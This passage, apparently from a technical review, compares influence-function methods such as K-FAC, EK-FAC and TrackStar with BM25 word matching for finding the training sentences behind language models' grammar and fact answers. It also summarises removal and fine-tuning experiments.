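| Damping | Less damping and more iterations, though a singular matrix always needs some |
| Unfinished or staged training | Unrolling, which needs records of the run |
| Straight-line estimate for a large group | Second-order terms, with mixed results in neural networks |
| Retraining ends in a different minimum | Nothing computed at the final parameters alone |

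ASTRA's gain over EK-FAC on ResNet-9 shows that the first kind of error can be large. The remaining gap to a perfect score comes from both the second kind of error and noise in the retrained models, and the score alone can't be used to tell how much each contributes.

### A controlled test on grammar

For pretrained language models, Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked sentences contain the pattern that the query depends on, which is easier than measuring exact effects. They removed every sentence with a given pattern that their filters could find, then trained one model on all the data and another on the filtered data. If only the first model gets a query right, it probably learned the answer from the removed sentences. They kept only those queries and checked whether the influence scores ranked the removed sentences highly.

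The training data ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammar query was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The researchers ranked 5 million sampled training sentences by the difference between their influence on the grammatical sentence and on the ungrammatical one. Taking the difference should cancel out whatever the pair has in common. The table gives results for the largest models. Its last column shows, for the best influence method, the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the pattern.

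| Pattern | Grammatical and ungrammatical example | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered data | Share of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% |
| Question word order | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
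| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |

K-FAC was the best influence method on all four patterns, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. The curvature correction therefore helps in pretraining too, at least for this task.

The influence estimates look weaker when compared with ordinary text search. BM25, a standard word-matching formula similar to TF-IDF, found reflexives with 100% precision, while K-FAC managed 30%. Reflexives are easy for BM25 because any sentence that contains "himself" contains a reflexive, but that also makes K-FAC's low score a more serious failure. BM25 matched the best influence method on question word order and did worse on the other two patterns.

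Many of the top-ranked sentences without the full pattern contained part of it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but its pronoun agrees with the subject, so a model could learn something about "himself" from it. The test counts such a sentence as a miss even if it influenced the model.

For reflexives and words that need a negative, finding the pattern also required comparing the two sentences in a pair, because ranking by influence on the grammatical sentence alone was not enough. Someone tracing an ordinary model output has no ungrammatical version whose influence they could subtract. The experiments used one random seed and only GPT-2-type models, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

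### Facts and word matching

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the same test on facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of. They counted a training sentence as a hit only if it mentioned both Warsaw and Poland. At most 35% of the top ten sentences were hits for a model trained on 5.6 billion tokens of mixed text, and at most 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind.

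In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one of the two names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives one name in a very short text a lot of weight.

Facts were also harder to isolate. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first under three wordings. Among facts with enough support in the training data, filtering lowered accuracy only from 18.8% to 15.1% for mixed text and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia. That left 52 facts to test for mixed text and 261 for Wikipedia. Models can apparently guess some answers from related facts or how common a name is, so sentences that state the fact may not be the main cause of the answer.

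Earlier studies had similar results. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar was worse than BM25 at retrieving passages that state the fact in question, although its passages did better in the tail-patch test. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They found documents supporting the fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

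Word matching is therefore a strong way to find where a fact appears in the training data, and it takes much less compute than influence scores. It can't show whether the model learned the fact there, but in these tests influence scores couldn't either.

### Removing the top-ranked examples

Dai and colleagues' grammar study tested whether influential sentences without the target pattern matter. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that didn't contain the pattern, about 2.5% of the training data, and retrained the model from scratch. For a query about reflexives inside a more complex sentence, one of the removed sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves."

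Removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 patterns and all five starting points. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the selected sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked as most similar to the queries. For the five patterns with enough direct examples to compare, it even lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern.

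Removing a pattern's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points when the sentences removed were those chosen for another pattern. This is good evidence that EK-FAC can find sentences that matter even when they would count as misses in a test like Sindlinger and colleagues'. But the evidence comes from removing large groups of sentences in a 67-million-parameter model, and Dai and colleagues warn that it doesn't show that the scores predict the size of an effect. The largest drops were generally on patterns that the models had barely learned.

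A fine-tuning experiment had less success. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used EK-FAC to find the examples that most affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. For four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the researchers deleted 2.5% of the fine-tuning data or doubled its weight. The effects were weak and sometimes went in the wrong direction, and other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern. A pretrained model may already have a tendency to answer or decline that a small change in the fine-tuning data can't shift much.

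When Luo and colleagues instead rewrote the responses in the same examples as refusals, the models declined to answer much more often. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect. The scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though they failed to predict the effect of deleting them.
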